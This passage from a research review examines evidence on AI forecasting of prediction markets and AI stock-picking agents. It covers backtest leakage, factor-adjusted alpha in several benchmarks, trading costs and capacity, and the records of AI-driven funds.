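| 1,610 questions from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 64 live markets, August 2025 | 0.100 | 0.111 | not tested |

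The middle row is the most relevant to investors, because it covers only politics, economics, financial markets and technology, and leaves out markets with little trading. The system did worse than the market price on these questions, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, did better than either. If the market gives an event 45% and the AI gives it 60%, the combined forecast is about 50%.

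The improvement over the market price is only about 4%, and the evidence for it is weaker than it would be with 1,610 independent questions. The questions come from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, and all of them resolved within about seven weeks.

Search results can also leak the outcome. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry and told it to use nothing after July 21, 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing the suspicious results hardly changed the score on ForecastBench, but they don't report the same check for the actively traded markets, where the gain was so small that even a few leaks could account for part of it. OpenAI's OSS-120b seemed to beat all the other models until they found that leaks had affected 57% of its questions.

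The live test rules out leaks, but the system's lead over the market in that test was too small to be statistically significant with 64 questions. Search was essential, because without it the system scored 0.361, much worse than it would have by answering 50% every time.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining model and market forecasts helps, in this case for markets on whether executives will use particular words in an earnings call. Models made better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the market's probability as a starting point to evaluate, especially when the market's forecast was uncertain. Mixing the two forecasts improved accuracy further. This test also used historical prices.

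Later evidence from ForecastBench is less encouraging. Many of its entrants are given a market price in their instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due. 442 of them did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh because the price given to entrants was ten days older, but about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying that older price.

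The superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the company Cassi AI both came close to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, with a p-value of 0.004 before correction. Dominus considers this uncorrected value fair to report because the Forecasting Research Institute had already singled out Cassi. But the Institute did so because Cassi led the leaderboard, so the score may still include some of the luck that put it there. Some of the "market" prices also come from Metaculus, where users submit forecasts and nobody trades, so the benchmark is weaker than its name suggests.

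The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI tied with the market and wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, which also draws on the newspaper's analysis, reports that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so that comparison covers only about 16.

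### Why matching the experts may earn nothing

A system that copies the market price will get an excellent Brier score and never find a trade. Good Judgment cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system can also arrive at the market price independently, by using the same news as the traders. It would then match expert forecasters without having any information that the price doesn't already reflect. For this reason, *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test in which AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, measures profit.

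What matters for profit is how far the price tends to be wrong in the direction of the AI's disagreement:

expected profit per contract = weight on the AI × (AI's probability − price) − costs

Suppose a contract trades at 45 cents and the AI gives the event a 65% chance. If the AI's forecast should get a weight of 0.33, as in the test on actively traded markets, the best estimate is 51.6%. The expected profit is then 6.6 cents before costs, compared with 20 cents if the AI were trusted completely. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 3 cents, a trade is worth making only when the AI and the market differ by more than about 9 points. The weight is also uncertain, and at 0.12, the lower end of Alur and colleagues' range, they would have to differ by more than 25 points.

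By the same formula, a forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still make money if its disagreements with the market contain some information and it doesn't bet as though they were entirely right.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him but gives no trading records, and founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it.

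A large fund would also struggle to repeat such profits. Alur and colleagues set their cutoff for an actively traded market at only 5,000 contracts over its lifetime. If each contract pays $1, a fund that bought 500 of them at an expected profit of 6.6 cents each would expect to make about $33, before costs and any effect of its own buying on the price.

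## Testing whether AI agents can pick stocks

A trading agent turns its forecasts into a portfolio by deciding which shares to look at, how much of each to buy and when to sell. Most people judge it by its return. Researchers have given language models control of simulated portfolios in past and live markets. In one live test, the 20 shares that a chatbot rated highest beat the index by 24 percentage points in nine months. Two later studies found that almost none of their agents' returns came from picking the right shares.

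### How an agent places a trade

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple agent that makes a decision every fifth trading day. After the New York market closes at 4 p.m., ordinary software writes a prompt describing the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and 56 large US companies. For each company, the prompt includes recent returns, other price indicators and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours.

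The model reads the prompt once and returns a list of orders, such as putting 8% of the portfolio into a chipmaker and selling half of a holding in a bank. The agent can own at most ten stocks and can't borrow or sell short. The software fills the orders at the next morning's opening price, deducts trading costs and tracks the portfolio's value until the next decision.

Other agents choose what to look up. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose first prompt contained only their account details and the trading rules. The agents had to use tools to screen the market, compare shares and check their plans against the limits on each holding. If an agent failed to submit valid orders after several attempts, it made no trades that day.

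A good return from either kind of agent can mislead an investor. The simulation may have misdated the news, the agent may simply have owned shares while the market was rising, or the agent may have been lucky.

### News that arrives too early

Many backtests match news to prices by date alone, so they treat results announced at 4:05 p.m. on Tuesday as known at that day's 4 p.m. close. The simulated trader buys at the closing price and profits from the price jump on Wednesday morning.

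Using data from 2026, Wang measured the effect with a trading rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut.

| Average profit per trade | News matched by date | News matched by time of publication |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Headlines published after the close | 103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

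All of the apparent profit came from trades on the 178 headlines published after the close. The other trades lost an average of about 15 basis points each, even when the backtest matched news by date.

The same mistake can make a language model seem better at interpreting news than it is. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, sort headlines into 22 kinds of good and bad news. Five of the 22 significantly predicted the next day's return when Wang matched the news by date. When Wang used the correct times, none did, and the apparent profit from bad earnings news fell from 0.79% to 0.08%.

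Seeing the evening's news early produces a false profit only if the simulated trader can also buy at the price from before the news came out. When Wang showed agents the evening headlines before they decided but still made them buy at the next morning's open, their returns didn't improve. Checking a backtest therefore requires knowing both when each headline came out and which price the trade used.

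Wang also built an automatic check for leaks. It replays an agent's recorded decisions in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If the prompts up to that day change, future information has leaked into them. Wang tested the check on 48 planted leaks. It caught all of them when the chosen days were ones when the agent traded, but missed 12 when they were fixed points in the year.

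### Separating skill from exposure

The S&P 500 lost 18.6% in 2022. An agent that kept half its money in an index fund and half in cash would have lost about 9%, beating the market by more than nine points without any skill. To remove this kind of effect, Wang estimates each agent's alpha with the usual factor regression, using market, size, growth and momentum factors. The market factor is the S&P 500's return minus the return on cash (short-term US government debt). The growth factor is the return on the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus the S&P 500's. The size factor compares small companies with large ones, and the momentum factor compares recent winners with recent losers.

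Suppose an agent earns 12% more than cash in a year when the market factor returns 15% and the growth factor 10%. If the agent's exposures are 0.6 to the market and 0.3 to growth, those exposures account for 0.6 × 15% + 0.3 × 10%, or all 12%. The agent's alpha is zero, and an investor could have earned the same return from two index funds and some cash.

Zhu and colleagues start from what the agent owned. Each day they compare all the shares in their market and estimate how much extra return came with each of nine traits, such as momentum or volatility:

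share's return = return common to all shares + (share's exposure to a trait × that trait's return, summed over the traits) + remainder

They then multiply each remainder by the agent's holding in that share and add up the results to get the agent's selection alpha.

### How uncertain a Sharpe ratio is

A Sharpe ratio calculated from daily returns has a standard error of roughly

standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(years of data)

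The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the measured ratio, so an agent that scores 1 over a single year could have a true ratio anywhere from −1 to 3. Across Wang's 26 test runs of about a year each, the 95% range was typically 3.9 wide, close to the width of 4 in this example.

Language models add a second kind of luck, because they don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the simulation's random choices. The returns within each pair ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run per model isn't enough to rank most of them. Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of luck, but the runs still share the luck of a particular year.

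### The strongest positive result

Chen and Pu's experiment is the strongest evidence that an AI agent can pick stocks. Every trading night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading US chatbot about each company in the Russell 1000. They always used its latest version, turned on web search, and let it choose what to read. It rated each share from −5 to +5 for periods ranging from a day to a year, producing nearly 156,000 sets of ratings.

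The model finished its ratings before the market opened. The simulated portfolio then bought the 20 highest-rated shares at the opening price, put more money into larger companies, and updated its holdings at the next day's open. The model couldn't have memorised the outcomes or seen them in misdated news, because they hadn't happened yet when it gave its ratings.

Chen and Pu report an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. The skill seems limited to the very top of the ranking.

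| Portfolio | Alpha per day | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 18.8 basis points | 2.21 |
| Top 20 | 18.4 basis points | 2.46 |
| Top 50 | 15.8 basis points | 2.34 |
| Top 100 | 11.8 basis points | 2.00 |

Beyond about the 100th share, alpha was close to zero. Across all the shares, the correlation between the one-day rating and the next day's return was 0.00.

The lowest-rated shares didn't reliably do worse than the market after adjusting for exposures. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is clear, while companies bury bad news in reassuring language. That may be right, but the test is too imprecise to show that the model can't find losers. In their regression table, the bottom 20 shares have an alpha of −12.9 basis points a day, with a 95% range of about −38 to +12. The model could be nearly as good at finding losers as winners and still have produced this result.

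The headline Sharpe ratio of 2.43 is also imprecise. Nine months is 0.75 years, so the standard error is 1 ÷ √0.75, or about 1.15, and the 95% range is roughly 0.2 to 4.7. The regressions cover only 158 trading days, and using that period would widen the range to between −0.1 and 4.9. The index rose 26% in those nine months, so even a ratio well above zero wouldn't show that the model had picked good shares. The alpha's t-statistic is a better test of the model's picks, but at 2.46 it is below the threshold of 3 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed for new signals.

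The draft, which Chen and Pu label preliminary, also contains two different sets of results. The text gives the figures above, but the regression tables show an alpha of 33.4 basis points and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. A portfolio with the average return in those tables would have gained roughly 75% in 158 days. Chen and Pu report a gain of about 50%, so the lower figures in the text are probably more accurate.

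### What else could explain the alpha

Chen and Pu estimate that their portfolio moved about 0.3% for each 1% move in the market. They interpret this as a preference for defensive shares, but the three companies with the highest average ratings were Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft. Broadcom and Nvidia are chipmakers, whose shares usually swing more than the market.

One possible cause is a timing mismatch. Chen and Pu measure returns from one morning's opening to the next, while the standard published factors run from close to close. If they used those factors unadjusted, each day's portfolio return and market return would overlap only during trading hours, and the regression would probably understate the portfolio's market exposure. If the true exposure was 1.2, the regression missed 0.9 of it. The market beat the risk-free rate by about 0.11% a day over the period, so the missing exposure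 would account for about 10 of the 18.4 basis points.

The portfolio may also have been one large bet on the boom in building AI data centres. About half of the 20 companies with the highest average ratings supply chips, equipment, electricity or building work for data centres, including the cooling company Vertiv and the electrical contractor EMCOR. None of the six factors in the regression measures exposure to this boom, so if these shares rose together, the gain would count as alpha. Spotting the boom in April 2025 might have taken skill, but it would be a single correct call rather than 20 separate ones each day.

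Another investor using the same chatbot might have ended up with different stocks, because its ratings vary from one answer to the next. Chen and Pu asked it to rate 30 stocks about 350 times each. When they split the answers in half and averaged each half, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.94. But the portfolio used single answers, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the averages. Averaging several answers might therefore improve the rankings.

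Chen and Pu say they keep updating their results in a public repository. The results since January 2026 are the ones worth examining, because Chen and Pu had chosen to highlight the top 20 by then.

### Ten agents trading Chinese shares

Zhu and colleagues built KTD-Fin, a benchmark in which ten models traded stocks over the period from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. The stocks came from the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. The researchers hid names and dates to keep the models from using their memory of the period. In a smaller test with the names visible, one model justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although it had received only price and volume data.

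The index returned 36.9%, and five of the ten agents beat it. The table shows each agent's total return and how many percentage points each source contributed. The contributions don't add up to the total return because they are averages across several runs and leave out compounding, while the total return is the median across runs.

| Model | Total return | Return common to all shares | Style traits | Selection alpha |
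|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
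| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

Qwen beat the index by 48 points because it held shares with traits that paid well in this period. Its choice of individual shares added nothing. Nine of the ten agents had a negative selection alpha, and the tenth's was almost exactly zero.

The large negative selection alphas may reflect trading costs as well as bad stock picks. The four agents with the worst selection alpha also traded the most. The three sources add up to the portfolio's whole return, so if that return is measured after trading costs, those costs lower selection alpha. The table also gives no margins of error, and some of them must be wide. GPT-5.5's median run returned 61%, but its sources add up to an average of only 37%. Compounding can't explain a gap that large, so its runs must have differed a lot.

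Conventional machine learning did at least as well as the language models. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional models on Chinese data from before the test. The best returned 87%, about the same as Qwen, but its largest fall was 7%, compared with 24% for Qwen. Picking the best of 18 after the test overstates how well conventional models perform, but several of the others also beat the index with smaller falls than the language models had.

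Klement (2026) cites these results in *AI cannot pick stocks* as evidence that AI is still some way from improving stock picking. The test is too narrow to support that title, because the agents saw only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, with no news, accounts or company names. An analyst given only that information would also struggle, because traders have been searching the same data for decades. The test shows that language models are not unusually good at reading price charts, but it did not examine whether they can profit from reading about companies.

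### Ninety-one runs in three US markets

In Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, the agents did get news. It tests six models in a rising market (January 2 to November 11, 2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash followed by a rebound (2020). The table shows average returns from the runs that hid company names and dates.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
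| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models beat the S&P 500 in 2022, but only because they kept so much in cash. They were poor at choosing when to hold cash. On average, the agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020 and 14% when it hit bottom in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

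The trend-following rule beat every model in two of the three periods. Part of its 67.4% return in 2020 comes from hindsight, because the 56 companies it chose from are very large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% that year. The agents chose from the same list, but no model averaged as much as 40.1%.

Across all 91 runs, including some with real names, no alpha was statistically significant. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts. A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year and would have to reach roughly 14% to be significant. The average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the typical agent is very unlikely to have had a positive alpha.

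Wang also scored individual trades, which gives far more data than a year's return. For each of 9,101 purchases and sales, he replaced the share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents' actual average was the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, so there was no sign that a few were skilled.

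All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive headlines, but this didn't measurably help them. The correlation between the news score and the next week's return relative to the S&P 500 was 0.004. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points, with a 95% range from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving them another company's headlines didn't make a significant difference either. These ranges allow for a benefit of two or three points, which would matter to a fund, but not for one near 46% a year.

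Memory could have helped the agents in 2020 and 2022, since every model's training data extended beyond those years. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022 (its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves), but it still earned no significant alpha. Look-ahead bias normally inflates backtest results, so the lack of alpha despite it is more convincing.

The benchmark's limits affect how it compares with Chen and Pu's experiment. Wang used small and mid-size models, called each one once per decision and gave it no tools. He also tested them only on very large companies, for which Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found no price drift after bad news. An agent that reads about smaller companies might do better.

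### What live contests can establish

Live contests also rule out memorised outcomes, but they have been short. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models managed portfolios of 15 US shares for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. All made money, returning between 1.8% and 6.3%. The main results don't compare these returns with an index or adjust them for exposure, so they can't show whether any model picked stocks well.

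The Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. Over fifty days, or about 0.2 years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 2.2, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. The models chose from the same 15 shares, so much of the luck in their results was shared. This makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than the standard error suggests, but fifty days is still far too few to rank them.

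Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing, by recalculating their returns as if each had held the positions it chose several days earlier. If the agents were responding to fresh information, the delay should have lowered their returns. It lowered them by about two points on the prediction market Polymarket. For shares, a two-day delay slightly raised returns, which suggests that the agents' latest decisions added little. Even without the delay, 17 of the 21 models lost money on Polymarket, and one lost 58%.

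Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran a similar contest called Agent Market Arena. Four agent designs, each combined with five language models, traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The paper concludes that agents can consistently outperform buying and holding, but its own table doesn't support this. The best agent made 40.8% on Tesla, while an investor who held the stock would have made 46.9%.

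For each of the four assets, one design modelled on a hedge fund team got exactly the same return with all five language models, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla. The paper describes this as a sign of robustness, but the identical results suggest that the choice of language model had no effect on the trades, so the contest is a poor guide to which model trades best.

A two-month contest can show that an agent follows instructions, submits valid orders and avoids ruinous bets. It can hardly detect skill, because an agent would need a true Sharpe ratio of about 5 to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in that time.

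### Why the studies disagree

The gap between Chen and Pu's estimate of 46% a year and Wang's average of −2.3% is too large for luck in Wang's sample to explain. The most obvious difference is how much information the models had. Chen and Pu's model could search the web freely, while Wang's agents got three headlines per company and Zhu and colleagues' agents got none. The strength of the models may matter too. Zhu and colleagues gave leading models only price data, and Wang gave news to weaker models, so neither study tested a leading model with access to the web.

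The number of companies probably explains less than it seems to. Chen and Pu's model chose from about 1,000 companies and Wang's agents from 56, but Chen and Pu put more money into larger companies, and many of the model's top picks were very large companies of the kind that Wang's agents could also buy. Trading frequency is unlikely to be the main reason either, because portfolios based on Chen and Pu's weekly and monthly ratings had alphas of about 17 basis points a day, nearly as high as the daily version's.

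The remaining explanation is that Chen and Pu's result comes mostly from exposure and luck. Their regression may have understated the portfolio's market exposure, and it had no factor for the AI boom. In the two later studies, agents with impressive returns often turned out to have no skill at selecting stocks. This is strong evidence about the agents tested and a good reason to doubt a single nine-month result, but it doesn't rule out that a better model with web search can pick stocks.

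### A test that would settle it

Chen and Pu could remove some of the doubt with little extra work, using the ratings they have already collected. They could recalculate the factors from one market opening to the next, add a factor for companies that benefit from AI spending, and compare each of the 20 shares with random shares from the same sector. If the alpha remained after all three changes, it would be much harder to dismiss.

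A new test should separate the effect of the model from the effect of the information. Researchers could run four agents on the Russell 1000 at the same time:

| | Live web search | Prices and three headlines per company |
|---|---|---|
| One of today's strongest models | Agent A | Agent B |
| A mid-size model | Agent C | Agent D |

They would publish the rules in advance, run each agent several times a day and average its ratings, and trade at the opening price. All four agents would trade in the same market on the same days, so comparing them would cancel out much of the effect of luck. If web search gives a strong model an edge, A should beat B. If A and C do equally well, the strength of the model matters little.

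The researchers should also compare A with random selection, since A could beat the other three and still have no skill. *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?* (Fatouros and Metaxas, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to evaluate live monthly recommendations from MarketSenseAI, a system already in use.

The smaller the true alpha, the longer the test must run. If it is 18.4 basis points a day and the returns are as noisy as Chen and Pu's, the expected t-statistic would reach 3 after about a year. Halving the alpha would quadruple the time needed to about four years, and developers would replace the models several times before then. Researchers could switch to each new version as it came out, as Chen and Pu did, but the test would then measure the value of always using the latest model rather than any particular model's ability to pick stocks.

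## Costs, competition and the record of AI-run funds

An agent that passed such a test might still not make money for its investors. Trading costs can wipe out the gains from a small edge, and a large edge attracts competitors who can shrink it. The returns of real funds reflect both effects, but few AI funds have long records, and it is often unclear how much the AI contributed.

### When a correct forecast earns nothing

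Suppose a model picks shares that beat the market by an average of 10 basis points over the next day. A fund that pays 5 basis points to buy each share and 5 to sell it does no better than the market, even though the model has skill.

A fund that trades more cheaply, at 2 basis points a side, would keep 6 of the 10. But its own orders also move the price, and this market impact grows with their size. A common rule of thumb is

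impact = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ the day's trading volume)

so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The table applies the rule to a share with a daily volatility of 1.5% and $450 million of trading a day.

| Order | Impact of buying and selling | Profit left from the 6 basis points | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2 basis points | 4 basis points | $8 |
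| $80,000 | 4 basis points | 2 basis points | $16 |
| $180,000 | 6 basis points | 0 | $0 |
| $320,000 | 8 basis points | −2 basis points | −$64 |

A fund that finds 100 such trades a day makes the most money with $8 million, earning about $400,000 a year, or 5%. With $2 million it would earn 10%, but that is only $200,000. With $18 million it would earn nothing. The rule is rough, especially for orders this small, but it shows why a strategy has a limited capacity, meaning that only so much money can be invested in it before its own trading removes the profit.

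Capacity depends heavily on the size of the edge. A slower signal that leaves 60 basis points after fixed costs, instead of 6, would break even on orders 100 times as large. A large fund therefore has little use for a forecast worth a few basis points that lasts only a day.

Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, seems to have grown too large for its strategy. It lagged its rivals for years, partly because it was too big to exploit brief mispricings, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Bridgewater shrank the fund, and the whole firm's assets fell from about $150 billion in 2022 to $102 billion. Pure Alpha gained 34% in 2025. The smaller size can't explain all of that gain, since 2025 was also the best year for hedge funds in general since 2009. Shrinking also reduced the firm's fee income, and two of its seven institutional shareholders sold their stakes back at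 a discount.

### How an edge decays

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 signals that researchers had reported as predicting share returns. Compared with the original studies, returns from the signals were 26% lower in the years between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on how much of the original return came from data mining, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the signals and traded on them.

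If a signal earned 10 basis points per trade in the original study, it would earn 7.4 before publication and 4.2 afterwards, based on these averages. After publication, a fund with fixed costs of 2 basis points a side would keep only 0.2 basis points per trade, even before market impact. The declines were larger for signals that had looked most profitable and smaller in shares that are expensive to trade.

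An edge that comes from a widely sold AI model could fade faster, because a rival can subscribe to the same model without waiting for a paper. If four funds each send the $80,000 order from the table at the same time, their orders total $320,000, and each fund loses 2 basis points, whereas one fund trading alone would have gained 2. If some funds buy earlier, the price will have moved before the others buy. The headline strategy's falling return may be an example. Meng and Chen (2026) build a model in which AI investors who learn from the same data destroy their own excess returns, though its hedge fund results are simulated.

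Private data can preserve an edge, because rivals can't reproduce the forecast. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic equities at Jupiter Asset Management, told Hedgeweek in November 2026 that his team had been collecting data live for 20 years. The data include records of the team's own trades, which it uses to estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost. "Money cannot buy this kind of data," he said. Faster execution also helps, because a fund can capture more of a price move. If half of a 10 basis point move happens in the first minute after the news, a fund that needs two minutes to trade can capture at most 5 basis points.

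### What counts as an AI fund

A fund that invests in AI companies isn't necessarily run by AI. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had concentrated on AI-related shares, had to sell all its public stock positions after steep losses, according to a CNBC report quoted by Kolivakis (2026) in *Top Funds' Activity in Q2 2026*. Its losses show the risk of betting heavily on AI companies, not how well AI picks investments.

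Among funds that use AI, one might let a model place trades while another uses a chatbot to summarise documents. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) used a language model to sort more than 116,000 regulatory filings from investment advisers into categories, ranging from advisers whose AI directly drives investment decisions to those that mention AI only as a risk. A fund may still exaggerate its use of AI when describing itself, or leave out methods it wants to keep secret.

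Hedge funds also choose whether to report their returns to databases. When failed funds drop out of a database, the average return of those left is too high, which is called survivorship bias. Suppose five of ten AI funds gain 20% and five lose 10%, for an average of 5%. If three of the losers close and drop out, the average of the remaining seven is 11.4%. A firm can also test several funds with its own money and start reporting only the one that did well, along with its past returns. Both problems especially affect indices of AI hedge funds, such as the one from the data company Eurekahedge, because they contain few funds.

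### An AI stock picker on public record

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's, have to publish their returns. The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF, or AIEQ, has a record going back to October 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Its issuer, Amplify ETFs, says the fund uses IBM's Watson platform to choose US shares by analysing news, social media, analysts' reports and financial statements.

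According to ETF Central's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*, the fund gained 7.4% in the first ten months of 2026 and 74% over the three years to October 30. It had $111 million in assets. It charged 0.75% a year, compared with about 0.03% for the cheapest S&P 500 index funds. ETF Database's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF* compares the fund's returns with two averages for similar funds, as of about June 2026.

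| Return per year | AIEQ | ETF Database category | FactSet segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 23.2% | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Three years | 19.1% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Five years | 6.6% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

This comparison may make AIEQ look better than it should. Large companies did very well in these years, so averages this low suggest that the comparison groups contain many funds that hold smaller companies. AIEQ's two largest holdings, by contrast, were Nvidia and Apple.

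AIEQ's result is much worse against a broad index. Trackinsight gives the fund a total return of 17.6% over the five years to March 11, 2026, or about 3.3% a year. The MSCI World index of shares in developed countries returned about 12.5% a year over the five years to February, according to UBS (2026). By about June, AIEQ's five-year return had doubled to 6.6% a year, largely because the fund gained 11% in the latest three months. An advertiser could make the fund look good or bad by choosing the benchmark and the end date.

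### AI hedge funds before and after 2017

Chen, Sialm and Xu compared hedge funds more systematically, examining 7,896 US funds from 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and generate trading signals. They used the descriptions from each year, so funds that later rebranded themselves should not count as early AI funds.

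Before 2017, AI funds beat other funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year. Since then, according to NBER's summary, their lead has been statistically indistinguishable from zero. It shrank by about 6 basis points a year, and the funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead too. This is consistent with competition reducing the advantage of using AI but doesn't prove it, because most of the early funds could have been using similar strategies that stopped working for other reasons.

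AI funds also beat non-AI funds run by the same firms by about 35 basis points a month. That makes it less likely that AI funds did well only because better firms ran them. But a firm may give its AI fund its best researchers, and this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the software.

The results depend on how researchers identify AI funds and compare their returns. An August 2025 version of the same study found that AI funds' returns moved together more than other funds' did, while the 2026 version finds the opposite. Both versions find that the early lead faded.

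### Bridgewater's artificial investor

Bridgewater runs one of the largest funds that openly rely on AI. Its AIA Labs aims to build an "artificial investor" that matches or exceeds human experts at everything investors do, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*. The lab also built the forecasting system that improved slightly on prediction-market prices. Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, leads the lab and has been thinking about machine learning in investing since 2012, Fortune (2024) reported.

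The resulting fund, AIA Macro, bets on broad economic trends. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) reports that the fund had grown to more than $4.5 billion and gained 16.4% in 2026 up to September 29. Bridgewater's Pure Alpha fund gained 18.4% in the first nine months of the year. The gap was much wider in 2025, when the AIA strategy gained 11% and Pure Alpha gained 34%, according to Institutional Investor (2026). The average hedge fund gained about 12.6% that year, according to figures in GMT8 Press' *Hedge funds collectively had a big harvest last year* (2026).

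AIA Macro has returned 13.2% a year since its launch in late 2023. Short-term US government debt returned about 4.8% a year over a similar period, so the fund beat cash by roughly 8.4 points a year. Institutional Investor calls the strategy "AIA Labs 15", and the 15 is probably its volatility target. If actual volatility has been near 15%, the fund's Sharpe ratio is about 0.56. Over a little under three years, that gives a t-statistic of about 0.9, so luck could easily explain this respectable start.

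The figures come from unnamed people, and Hedgeweek doesn't state what the fund charges or whether the returns are before or after fees. If the fund charged, for example, 2% a year plus 20% of the remaining profit, a return of 13.2% after fees would require about 18.5% before them.

### The long-running quantitative firms

The Medallion fund at Renaissance Technologies has the best record in quantitative investing, and it used statistical learning long before the current boom in AI. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Its fees rose to 5% of assets a year plus 44% of profits. Luck can't plausibly explain returns this high over three decades, so they are good evidence that machines can find profitable patterns in prices.

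Few investors can benefit from Medallion, though. Renaissance closed the fund to outsiders and limited its size to about $10 billion, presumably because its strategies would earn a lower return on more money. Medallion is also the most famous survivor among many funds, so its success is weak evidence of how the next AI fund will perform.

Other established firms also did well. D.E. Shaw, Citadel and Qube Research & Technologies made double-digit returns in 2025, GMT8 Press reports. But D.E. Shaw and Citadel also employ many human traders, so their returns don't show how much AI added. Citadel's largest fund gained 5.9% in July 2026, its best month since 2022. At the end of that month, Citadel bought the shares that Situational Awareness had to sell. That purchase required available cash and good relations with banks as well as forecasts.

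### Did AI improve the funds, or did better funds adopt AI?

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (*Generative AI and Asset Management*, 2025) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in hedge funds' trades, using the shareholdings that large investment managers in the United States must disclose every quarter. For each of 644 hedge fund firms, they first tried to explain quarterly changes in holdings with five ordinary variables, such as company size and past returns. They then added 14 scores that ChatGPT had produced from each company's earnings call, on topics such as future revenue and hiring.

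reliance on AI = share of trading explained with ChatGPT's scores − share explained without them

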